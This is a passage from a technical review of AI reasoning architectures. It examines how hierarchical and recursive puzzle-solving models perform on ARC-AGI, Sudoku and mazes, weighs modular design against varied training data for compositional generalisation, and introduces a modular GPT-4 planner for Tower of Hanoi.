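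The two speeds address a weakness of loops. When a network repeatedly updates a single state, each pass tends to change it less than the one before, until further passes have almost no effect. In this model, the low-level state settles while the high-level state stays fixed. The high-level state then updates, and the low-level state has to settle again in response. Wang and colleagues call this a reset, although the low-level state's values carry over into the next cycle.

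The six updates make up one segment, and an outer loop runs up to 16 segments on a puzzle, each starting from the states in which the previous one ended. During training, the model gives a complete answer after every segment, and the training program compares it with the correct solution and adjusts the weights before the next segment. The model therefore practices improving a half-finished attempt. To save memory, the program traces the cause of an error back through only the last update of each network. Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem about loops whose states have stopped changing.

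The last component determines when the model stops. After each segment, a small extra output uses the high-level state to estimate the values of stopping and continuing. Stopping has a value of 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of continuing is the value predicted for the next segment. If the estimates are 0.6 for stopping with the current grid and 0.9 for continuing, the model runs another segment.

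Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, calculated the resulting depth of the network. Each cycle makes three passes through four layers, each segment has two cycles, and there are up to 16 segments, which gives up to 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers in sequence. The model stores only eight different layers and uses each of them 48 times on average at that depth. Reusing layers lets it avoid the fixed-depth limit without a chain of thought.

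The high-level network's wiring qualifies it as a higher module, but whether it interprets or regulates anything depends on what training puts into its state. The stopping output looks more like self-regulation, much like Nelson and Narens's student deciding when to stop studying. But *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) reports that the released program uses this output only in training. On the test puzzles that produced the model's scores, the program almost always runs all 16 segments regardless of the output. When Ge and colleagues let the model stop itself, it scored no better than when it ran to the end.

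### What ARC-AGI tests, and what the model scored

The result that attracted attention was on ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, every loose shape might drop to the bottom of the grid. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell has to be right. The benchmark varies the rules from task to task to reward learning something new from a few examples, which people do easily, over stored knowledge. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025, with tasks that often combine several rules or make a rule depend on context.

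Wang and colleagues reported that a model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples with no pretraining on text, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. The program rotated, reflected, shifted and recoloured the grids to make about a thousand variants of each example, so the full training set was larger than 1,000 examples.

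They also tested the models on Sudoku puzzles so hard that a good solving program has to guess and backtrack 22 times on average. After training on 1,000 of these, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 55.0% of new ones. It also found the shortest path through 74.5% of large mazes. The language models solved none of the puzzles or mazes. Wang and colleagues' description of the Sudoku result as nearly perfect applies only to a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

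"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" compares its model with an ordinary eight-layer transformer of the same size, trained on the same examples. The transformer got 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and solved no Sudokus or mazes. But it lacked the outer loop and the learned stopping as well as the hierarchy, so any of the three could have made the difference.

### The ARC Prize ablations

Two months later, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, examined these features separately. The analysts first tested the model on 100 hidden tasks, and it scored 32%. The drop from its score on the public tasks was at the high end of normal, but they thought a model that had merely overfitted those tasks would have fallen to about 10%. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which they did not consider meaningful progress.

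They then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of equal size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five points of the original. With only one segment, the two scored the same. The two-module model does more computation per segment, which may explain some of the gap.

The outer loop made much more difference. Going from one segment to two, a single round of refinement, added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came through training. A model trained with 16 segments but limited to one on the test still scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one. Training the network to refine its answers had evidently improved its first answer.

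ARC Prize also examined where the model's knowledge came from. The original training set contained the example pairs from 960 tasks, including the 400 on which the model was later tested. This was within the rules because the test answers stayed hidden. When the analysts trained the model only on the examples from those 400 tasks, it scored 31%, compared with 41% in the full set-up. Most of the score therefore came from learning the particular tasks in the test, and relatively little from general skill acquired on other tasks.

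A person looks at the examples and works out the rule on the spot. When the model solves a test grid, it receives the grid and an identification number for the task but not the examples, so the rule for that number has to be in its weights already. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a successor that works the same way. It solved 40% of the tasks with the correct numbers and none with blank or random ones. About 11 of the 40 percentage points came from solving a thousand variants of each grid and taking a vote. A good score by this method is weak evidence of the quick learning that the benchmark was meant to measure.

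### One network instead of two

Ge and colleagues went further than ARC Prize by removing the high-level module and its state, and gave the low-level network eight layers to keep the model the same size. This version performed about as well as the original, or slightly better, and finished in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, kept both states but interpreted them more simply. In the Tiny Recursive Model, the high-level state is the current answer, which the output network can turn into a Sudoku grid at any point. The low-level state holds working notes, like a student's scrap paper. Under this interpretation, the high-level state does not control the low-level one.

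A single two-layer network does both jobs. It updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the old notes, and then updates the answer once, using only the answer and the notes. Whether the inputs include the puzzle is enough to determine which job the network does. The table gives Jolicoeur-Martineau's results on the hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles.

| Model | Puzzles solved |
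|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model: one shared network, two states | 87.4% |
| The same with two separate networks | 82.4% |
| The same with seven states | 77.6% |
| The same with one state | 71.9% |
| The same, tracing errors through only the last updates | 56.5% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% |

The most surprising result is in the fifth row, where the tiny model lost nearly all of its advantage when it used the original's shortcut for tracing errors. Jolicoeur-Martineau had objected that the theorem behind the shortcut applies only to a loop that has settled, and that the original model stops far too early for that. The improvement from 55% to 87% therefore depended heavily on a better training method, and doesn't show that removing a module makes a system more intelligent.

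Separate networks may have scored five points lower than a single shared network simply because they made the model too big for its data. Two networks have twice as many parameters as one, and with only 1,000 puzzles to learn from, extra parameters make it easier to memorise them. A single network with four layers instead of two, which also doubles the parameters, did even worse, at 79.5%.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by comparing shared and separate modules with equal numbers of parameters. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by a simple rule. The two designs tied on arithmetic puzzles. Small changes in training had larger effects than the choice of design. In one pair of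 arithmetic runs, the program traced errors back through the same number of updates but chose different ones, and accuracy on unfamiliar problems was 71% in one run and 18% in the other.

The tiny model also improved on ARC-AGI, scoring 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. It needed a different kind of layer for these tasks and for mazes. Without that layer it solved no mazes, but using it lowered the Sudoku score from 87.4% to 74.7%.

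### What the two levels hold

If the high level were a planner, it should do the same job in every kind of puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested this by interfering with the original model's states while it worked. On Sudoku, freezing the high-level state after the first segments lowered the share of correct cells by about nine percentage points, while freezing the low-level state in the same way had almost no effect. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading that the high-level state holds the answer.

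The results were different for mazes. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the model's low-level state with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 points from the fifth segment onwards. Swapping the high-level state had little effect until the very end, when the model reads out its answer. This time, the low-level state held the partly worked-out route. Training had evidently divided the work differently for each puzzle, so the labels "planner" and "worker" describe the designers' intentions better than what the network learned.

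Rodrigues and Kang also looked for signs of monitoring. A simple classifier could predict from the model's states, with about 90% accuracy, whether the current grid broke a Sudoku rule. A regulator could use this information. But when they removed the directions in the state that the classifier relied on, the model did no worse than when they removed random ones. They therefore found no evidence that the model used the information in that form.

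These results also weaken the claim that the model is organised like a brain. Wang and colleagues had measured how many independent directions each state varies in, using a quantity called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ<sub>i</sub>)² / Σλ<sub>i</sub>²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If a state varies equally in ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if nearly all the variation is in one direction, it is close to 1. After training, the ratio across 100 Sudokus was about 90 for the high-level state and 30 for the low-level state. Before training, both were near 41. In the mouse cortex, higher areas also vary in more directions than sensory ones. Wang and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational. The high-level state's ratio may also be high simply because a state that holds the answers to 100 different puzzles has to vary in many directions, whether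 or not it directs anything.

### Repetition at equal cost

Removing the modules left the loop, which adds computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, compared a stack of 32 different layers with four layers run eight times, which takes the same number of operations. With one answer allowed per task on ARC-AGI-1, the stack scored 23.75% and the loop scored 40.0% with an eighth of the parameters. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues had already proposed a looped design in 2018, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly and can learn when to stop.

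Gao and colleagues then added a small operation that mixes information between neighbouring tokens and stopped tracing errors back through the first two of the eight passes. The resulting Universal Reasoning Model scored 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Replacing one standard function inside the layers with a simpler one cut the ARC-AGI-1 score to about 30%, a far bigger drop than anyone had found from removing the hierarchy.

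Repetition helps much more on Sudokus and mazes than on ARC-AGI-1. Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained the original model and compared it with a network that had no loop. The looped model solved 50.0% of the Sudokus against 18.3%, and 71.1% of the mazes against 8.0%, but only 32.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks against 30.75%. Sudokus and mazes need long chains of dependent steps, while many ARC tasks need only a few once the solver knows the rule. Roye-Azar and colleagues found a similarly small gain in the tiny model, which solved 38.25% of the ARC tasks after its first recursion step and 40.5% by the end.

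Even on Sudoku, the repetition doesn't much resemble human problem-solving. People usually fill in a hard grid one deduction at a time, but Ge and colleagues found that the trained model sometimes completed such a grid in two to four segments, changing many cells at once. In this respect it is closer to an image generator that starts with noise and refines the whole image in a few passes.

### Fast and slow information in one state

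The results seem to conflict over whether a model needs two states. Ge and colleagues removed one without reducing performance, and Rodrigues and Kang found that looped transformers with a single state matched the original model on Sudoku. But when Jolicoeur-Martineau removed one of the tiny model's states, its Sudoku accuracy fell by more than 15 points, to 71.9%. That is still well above the original model's 55.0%, so the likely explanation is that the original's score was low enough to match with one state.

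Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, suggest that the second state helps because it changes slowly. Their model, STRM, has one network, one state and one update rule:

s ← (1 − a) s + a f(s + x)

Here s is the state, x is the puzzle, and f is the network (the full rule also rescales s before the network reads it). The state holds 512 numbers, or channels, for each cell, and the rate a differs between them. At a rate of 1, a channel replaces its old value with the network's latest output. At the slowest rate, 1/49, it keeps 98% of its old value at each step, so it holds a running average over many steps. The network reads every channel, but the answer comes only from the slower half. A pattern in the fast channels can affect the answer only if the network keeps producing it long enough to change the slow ones.

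With equal data, parameters and computing power, STRM solved 92.1% of the hard Sudokus and the tiny model 88.3%, each measured at its best point in training. By the end of training the gap had widened to 91.2% against 77.3%, because the tiny model had begun to memorise its training puzzles. STRM also scored about eight points higher on a mixed set of pencil puzzles and matched the tiny model on mazes. It scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with the tiny model's published 44.6% and 7.8%. The Universal Reasoning Model scored higher still on ARC-AGI, but it has twice as many layers and trained for twice as long.

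Glass and colleagues then removed the features one at a time. Without any averaging, the model solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones, which is severe memorisation. Giving every channel the same moderately slow rate raised the score on new puzzles to 81.9%. Spreading the rates from fast to slow added nine points, and letting the answer come from all the channels lowered the score by about four. Most of the gain therefore came from slowing the state down, and a smaller but clear part came from mixing fast and slow channels.

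These ablations all used Sudoku with 1,000 training puzzles, where memorisation is a serious danger. The split might matter less with plentiful data. The results do have some independent support. Glass and colleagues report that *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) found that a plain looped transformer fails on the same Sudokus unless it has extra tokens for storing information.

### Evidence for keeping the modules

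The best evidence on the other side comes from language modelling. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, adapted the two-module design to predict text and compared it with a flat loop that repeats a single block. Both models had about 1.2 billion parameters. The two-module model reached a loss of 4.18, while the flat loop stayed near 7.6. At those losses, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token was about 1.5% for the two-module model and 0.05% for the flat loop. Five runs of the flat loop, at two sizes and with different settings, all stalled at about the same loss.

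Glass and colleagues cite this result as evidence against their own position, but it may be due more to flat loops failing to train than to hierarchy. A smaller flat loop, with 474 million parameters, did better than the large ones, at 6.4, and a network that gets worse as it grows has probably not learned properly. The two-speed model also had a gate that limits how far each step can change the state. Han describes this as an addition to the flat design, and in the puzzle solvers, slowing changes to the state helped more than any division into levels. The two-speed model led an ordinary transformer with four separate layers by only 0.23 after Han had tuned both, and trailed it by 0.20 in a standardised comparison without that tuning.

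One of Han's ablations is also evidence against using two speeds. When the slow module ran at every step, as often as the fast one, the loss was 4.08, better than the standard setting's 4.20. (That run also traced errors through a larger share of its steps, which may account for some of the gain.) If the result holds up, alternating between two separate modules helped with language, but running them at different speeds did not. Results from the puzzle solvers suggest the opposite. No one has yet trained a flat loop with fast and slow channels on text, which is the obvious next test.

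A second argument for hierarchy is that flat models may not improve as they grow. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers to the tiny model made it worse, and *Mela* (2026), a design for memory in AI models, returns to a hierarchy partly for this reason. A simpler explanation is that the larger model overfit the 1,000 training puzzles. But Shakhvalieva and colleagues found no consistent gain from larger networks even with more data, so nobody has shown that these flat designs improve with scale as language models do.

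The third piece of evidence concerns a different use of the stopping output. Glass and colleagues describe two later systems that run many attempts at the same Sudoku in parallel. Joshua Dillon's system takes the answer from whichever attempt stops first and solves 97%. Another, which Jolicoeur-Martineau helped to develop, uses the stopping output to choose among the attempts and solves 98.75%. Here an assessment of the work does determine what happens next, as the argument for higher modules requires. But the assessment comes from a small readout attached to the same network, not from a separate module with its own representation of the problem. STRM also reached 96.7% without any such assessment, just by running four times as many segments on each puzzle.

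Separate modules are not necessary for these puzzles, and there is little evidence that they are useful. Most of the success comes from the loop and the slow-changing state. Designers had to build both in, so the results don't support the view that a plain network will learn everything by itself. But neither feature is a higher module. The loop, like a chain of thought, only allows time for correction, and the slow-changing state keeps premature or memorised answers out of the result without interpreting what the rest of the system is doing.

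### Frontier models on ARC-AGI

Large language models overtook the small solvers on ARC-AGI soon after the original model appeared. By September 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. At the end of that year, *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (ARC Prize, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone and 54% when the company Poetiq ran it inside a program that repeatedly refines its answers, which raised the cost from $0.81 to about $30 a task. Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, so frontier systems can now do at least this well.

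Some of the lead may come from familiarity with the benchmark. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour names for the numbers in a grid, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so its training text had probably included many ARC tasks. The foundation therefore planned a third version for 2026, made up of unfamiliar games in which the solver has to explore and discover the goal.

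## New combinations of known parts: modular design against more varied data

The small puzzle solvers learned particular tasks well but picked up little that carried over to others. People, by contrast, can easily handle new combinations of parts they already know. A child who has just learned to skip can also skip backwards, or skip twice around a cone, without being taught either. Psychologists call this systematic generalisation. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability and are therefore poor models of the mind.

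The ability to combine known parts in new ways is a good test of design against scale. A network with a separate module for each part of a task ought to handle new combinations almost automatically, while a single network may need an enormous number of examples. However, the modules in this dispute mostly divide the work among themselves and are not higher modules. At most one small component, a router, decides which of them does the work. The results therefore bear on whether designers should divide a network at all, and anyone who wants to add a higher module already assumes that they should.

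### Fifty parts and 100,000 combinations

Suppose a household robot takes instructions with five slots (an action, a colour, an object, a place and a speed), as in "push the red cup to the shelf slowly". If each slot has ten options, there are 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 possible instructions, built from only 50 parts. A learner that treats every instruction as a separate item has to be trained on all 100,000. A sixth slot with ten options would raise that to a million while adding only ten parts.

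Ten instructions are enough to show the learner every part once, if the first instruction uses the first option in every slot, the second uses the second option, and so on. But "red" would then occur only with "push" and "cup", so the learner couldn't tell which word had which effect. If every slot contributes separately to the result, and the learner knows this, 46 instructions are enough. One serves as a starting point, and each of the other 45 changes a single slot to one of its nine remaining options. A sixth slot would require only nine more instructions.

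The saving depends entirely on the learner treating the slots as separate. Modular design builds this separation into the network, while advocates of scale expect a single network to learn it from the data.

### A proof that modules save examples

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, make a mathematical case for modules. They measure a task by its dimension, m, the number of independent ways the input can vary. A network with no built-in information about the task's structure must learn the right output across the whole input space, which grows exponentially with m. With ten sample points along each direction, for example, two dimensions require 100 points and nine require a billion.

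Their theorems describe a simplified network, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Real networks aren't like this, but theorists often use the approximation because it predicts some of their behaviour. In this model, a network with p parameters fails to capture the following share of the variation in the correct answers:

(p + 1)<sup>−r</sup>, where r = 1/Ω<sup>m</sup>

Boopathy and colleagues estimated the constant Ω at 1.57 for one of their experimental tasks. At that value, a network with 1,000 parameters misses about 6% of the variation when the task has two dimensions, 48% when it has five and 89% when it has nine.

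In the modular version, each module receives only b numbers that summarize the input, and the network adds up the modules' outputs. If the task has the same form, b replaces m in the formula. With one number per module, a network with 1,000 parameters has an error of only about 1%, whether the task has two dimensions or nine.

Boopathy and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the number of examples a modular network needs doesn't depend on the dimension of the task. Their proof assumes that the network has more than m × b parameters, and for a task with a single output the guarantee applies only when examples outnumber parameters. A task with more dimensions therefore needs a somewhat larger network and somewhat more data, but both grow in proportion to m rather than exponentially.

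The assumptions about the task are more restrictive. The task has to split into parts that each depend on only a few numbers, and the contributions of those parts have to combine by addition. Language often doesn't work like this. In "jump twice", "twice" acts on the meaning of "jump" instead of adding something to it. The network also has to be divided in the same way as the task, which ordinary training often fails to achieve.

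Boopathy and colleagues therefore devised a rule for choosing, before the main training begins, which summary of the input each module should receive. Imagine plotting the correct answers against one possible summary. If it is a good choice, inputs that look alike tend to have similar answers, and a smooth curve with small weights fits them. If it is a bad one, inputs that look alike have unrelated answers, and only large weights can force a fit. The rule adjusts the summary to make this quantity as small as possible:

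y<sup>T</sup>K<sup>−1</sup>y

Here y is the list of correct answers, and K is a table of how similar each pair of training inputs is when the summary replaces the full input. The result equals the sum of the squared weights that a perfect fit would need. The procedure starts from a different random summary for each module and is followed by ordinary training of the whole network.

The first experiment used a sum of wave-shaped functions, each depending on one direction in the input. The modular network needed fewer examples than a single network when it used the new rule, but did worse than the single network without it. In a harder version with 1,000 examples, the error was 1.30 for the single network, 0.56 for the modular network without the rule, and 0.39 for the modular network with it.

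Another experiment is closer to the robot example. Each input was several small photographs joined together, and the network had to identify the object in each one, choosing from ten classes. In one test, each input had six photographs, and no combination of classes appeared in both the training and test data. The single network identified 42.6% of the objects correctly, the ordinary modular network 45.3%, and the modular network with the rule 49.9%.

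The seven-point gain is useful but much smaller than one might expect from the theory. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that in practice their networks still needed more examples as the dimension rose, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks. Part of the gain may also come from sharing weights between modules, an advantage the single network did not have. All the modules in the photograph task used the same weights, so anything they learned about cats in one position applied to cats in the other five.

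### When training has to find the division

Earlier work had shown how hard it is for a network to find the right division by itself. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks on artificial tasks that each contained between 2 and 32 rules. Every example came with a label identifying the rule to apply. For the numbers 1 and 2, for instance, the right answer might be 3 if the rule was addition and 2 if it was multiplication.

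They compared four designs, which differ in how much of the division the designers supplied:

| Design | How the network divides the work |
|---|---|
| Single network | It has no modules. |
| Modular | Each module gives an answer and a confidence score, which determines how much its answer counts. |
| Modular, guided by the label | The label alone determines how much each module counts, but training has to match labels to modules. |
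| Modular, division supplied | The designers assign one module to each rule. |

The networks that were given a division won most comparisons, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to find their own division usually beat the single network, but often only slightly. With few rules, the single network did about as well and sometimes better.

The main problem was collapse, in which some modules do nothing while others handle several rules. One measure Mittal and colleagues used is 1 − R × q, where R is the number of modules and q is the share of the work that the least-used module does. If four modules share the work equally, q is 0.25 and the measure is 0. If one of them does none of the work, the measure is 1. Collapse got worse as the number of rules increased, which is when a good division of work would have helped most. It also affected the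 networks guided by the label, although they only had to learn which module went with which label. A module that does slightly better early in training probably receives more of the work, and so gets more practice.

This experiment is limited as evidence about data. Mittal and colleagues generated new examples for every training step, so no network ran short of them. Their harder tests used more widely spread numbers or sequences of a different length, and weren't designed to test new combinations of rules. But the networks with the supplied division did learn faster, which means they learned from fewer examples, since every step used new ones.

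Mittal and colleagues thought that designers would need additional ways to encourage specialisation, such as rewarding an even load across modules, a method used in some language models with learned routers. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for modular systems partly because they can learn from less data, provided that the network's division matches the task's, which is a hard condition to meet.

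### One transformer and 100,000 small grammars

The alternative is to keep a standard network and change its training data. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) took this approach and compared the result directly with people. The 25 participants learned an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, while "kiki" reversed the order of the items on either side of it.

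Participants had to work out these meanings from 14 examples and then interpret ten new instructions. One was "wif blicket dax kiki lug", and the correct answer was blue, green, red, green. Participants answered 80.7% correctly. When the answer was longer than any they had studied, they still got 72.5% right.

The network was an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million parameters. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In every episode it received some worked examples and had to interpret new instructions. Because the meaning of a word such as "dax" changed from one episode to the next, the network had to learn to infer meanings from the examples and combine those meanings, rather than memorise them.

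Lake and Baroni then froze the model's weights and tested it on the participants' language, which they had kept out of its training. When they sampled answers according to the probabilities the model assigned, 82.4% were correct. When they took only the most probable answer, the best of ten training runs got everything right.

The network also resembled people in the second sense of "human-like", the pattern of errors. It tended to do worse on the same instructions as people did, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten instructions. Like the participants, it sometimes translated each word into one circle, as if none of the words stood for an operation. But Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into its training, at about the rate at which people made them. The similarity therefore shows that a standard network can learn to imitate human errors, but not that it would make them without such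 training. The imitation was also imperfect, since word-for-word translations made up 56% of the network's errors and only 24% of people's.

A second test shows more clearly how much the training mattered. In a benchmark called SCAN, a network turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the network gets only one example of how to "jump" and must then process commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer trained in the ordinary way got 99.3% of these commands wrong. The error rate fell to 0.2% when the meanings of words changed between training episodes. However, Lake and Baroni also made this network's processing of its study examples somewhat modular, to help with longer sequences.

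The same method failed on every SCAN command that required a longer sequence of actions than any in training. On another benchmark, it failed on every sentence with a new kind of structure. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the words and combinations are new. They acknowledge that children don't learn by practising thousands of artificial grammars, though they think children may get better at combining words through more natural practice.

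Writing the program that generated the grammars also required knowing how such a language divides into words and operations. Lake and Baroni built this knowledge into the training data rather than the network.

### How much of the task training must cover

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used an even simpler network, a stack of fully connected layers with no loop. The modules in their experiments were parts of the task. Each module was a table of weights, and they made each task by adding a few of these tables together in varying amounts. The network received some numbers and a description of the task and had to calculate the right output.

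With 16 modules, combined up to three at a time, the networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is perfect) on combinations absent from their training. Scores were similar whether the description was a list of numbers, a sentence naming the modules or a set of worked examples, although some descriptions required a larger network.

More training tasks and larger networks both improved the results. The benefit of larger networks is not obvious, because they also have more room to memorise their training tasks. To explain it, Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can represent every combination with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising all the combinations takes a number that grows exponentially. The compact solution is simpler, and training tends to favour simple solutions, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

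Redhardt and colleagues could also identify which modules a task contained from the activity inside the successful networks, using a simple linear formula. In networks that failed on new combinations, much of this information was lost by the deeper layers, even when the input had included it explicitly. Successful networks had evidently learned to represent the parts of a task separately, but this doesn't mean that they had developed separate modules to process those parts, let alone a module to regulate the others.

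All of this depends on how well the training tasks cover the possibilities. Every module has to appear in training, and no group of modules may appear only with one another. The ten-instruction scheme for the household robot breaks the second condition, because "push", "red" and "cup" never occur apart. Even when the training tasks meet both conditions, performance falls if some modules appear only rarely. The 46-instruction scheme has this weakness, since 45 of the 50 parts occur only once. A learner that already treats the slots as separate can still learn from this scheme, but a single network may memorise the 45 exceptions, so it needs many examples of each part in varied combinations.

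Redhardt and colleagues list Boopathy and colleagues among those whose position their results challenge. But Boopathy and colleagues counted examples, while Redhardt and colleagues counted distinct tasks and generated as many new examples of each as training required. A single network might need only a few tasks but still need a great many examples.

Network size may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the wave experiments, the single networks had at most 128 units per layer, compared with 1,024 in most of Redhardt and colleagues' experiments. The single networks' error barely depended on how many modules the task contained, which suggests that they weren't using the task's structure, though larger networks might have. Redhardt and colleagues accept that architecture affects how much data a network needs, and found that transformers required fewer training tasks than their simpler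 networks.

### Variety and volume

Most of the other evidence suggests that the variety of training data matters more than the amount. *-CFQ* (2020), a study of questions put to a database, found that larger training sets kept reducing errors on new combinations but did not eliminate them at any size tested. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and diversity of data separately for image models and found that diversity drove the improvement.

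A larger language model doesn't make up for the wrong training examples either. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports tests on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When training included 100 two-step problems chosen because they did not reduce to simpler ones, the smallest model solved 17% of new two-step problems and the largest solved 25%, with 64 attempts at each problem. Models trained only on single steps, or with randomly chosen two-step problems, solved almost none at any size. Even with the right examples, the largest model solved only 1% to 2% of problems with three or four steps.

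*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can combine two skills in a new problem only if its training has shown how the output of one can fit the other. Training on each skill separately is not enough for longer problems. This resembles the requirement that a network be trained on each part of a task in varied combinations with other parts.

Some of the successes may also be artefacts of test design. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) raises this concern about many positive results for models that answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps. A seemingly new combination can be equivalent to a task the model already knows. For example, reversing a list and then sorting it gives the same result as just sorting it, so a network that can sort will pass without combining anything.

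### Where varied data is hard to get

Modular design can reduce the amount of training data needed when designers know how a task divides and build that division into the network. A single network can often learn to combine known parts in new ways if its training examples are varied enough, so modules don't seem necessary for this ability. They are most useful where varied examples are scarce or expensive.

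Robots are an obvious case, because each attempt takes time and may damage something. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that learned commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun. Six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns gave 180 possible commands. The robot trained on a third of them and succeeded on 85.1% of the rest. Four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns gave only 48 commands, and after training on a third of those, the robot succeeded on 29% of the rest. Although the smaller language had fewer words to learn, the robot met each one in fewer combinations.

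*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) separates two reasons why a robot may fail at a new sequence of actions. If training never included one of the actions, only broader training data will help. If training covered every action but not the combination, success depends more on how the robot represents and uses the instructions. A modular design could therefore make up for missing examples only in the second case.

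Redhardt and colleagues could control coverage because they had invented the tasks. With real-world data, the underlying parts are mostly unknown, so researchers can't check whether training covers them. Designers also can't divide a network correctly without knowing the parts, and Mittal and colleagues found that training often fails to find the right division on its own. In such cases more varied data is probably the better choice, because it can cover the parts of a task even if nobody has identified them.

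## Tower of Hanoi: planners built from separate modules

Planning puzzles allow a more direct test of higher modules. Researchers can build a planner in which one part checks what another proposes, then remove the checker and measure how much worse the planner performs. Tower of Hanoi suits this test well because Herbert Simon used it in the 1970s to study human problem-solving, and because adding a disk makes it harder without changing the rules.

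### Why n disks take 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves

The puzzle has three pegs and several disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) opens with this puzzle to introduce recursion, which means solving a problem by first solving smaller versions of it.

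The largest disk can move to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle one. The player therefore has to move the smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk across, and then move the smaller disks again, on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, so T(n) = 2<sup>n</sup> − 1

Solving the puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. Individual moves don't get much harder as the stack grows, so the larger puzzles mainly test whether a solver can keep going without a mistake.

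### Six copies of one language model

Language models often propose impossible steps in a plan, such as walking between two rooms that have no connecting door, although they can recognise the same step as impossible when asked about it separately. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) took this as a sign that the models have the abilities planning needs but don't combine them reliably. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, the later version in Nature Communications, gives the same interpretation.

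Mondal and colleagues built their Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) from six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4, each with its own instructions and, for this puzzle, a few worked examples. A short conventional program calls these modules in a fixed order. The researchers compare most of the modules with regions at the front of the brain.

| Module | Job | Brain region compared |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
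| Actor | Proposes two moves | None |
| Monitor | Checks each move against the rules and explains any violation | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the position after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

MAP's modules correspond only loosely to brain regions. Its Monitor checks one move at a time against written rules, whereas Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate detects conflict. All six modules also share the same weights, unlike brain regions. The experiments measured task success and did not compare the modules with brain recordings.

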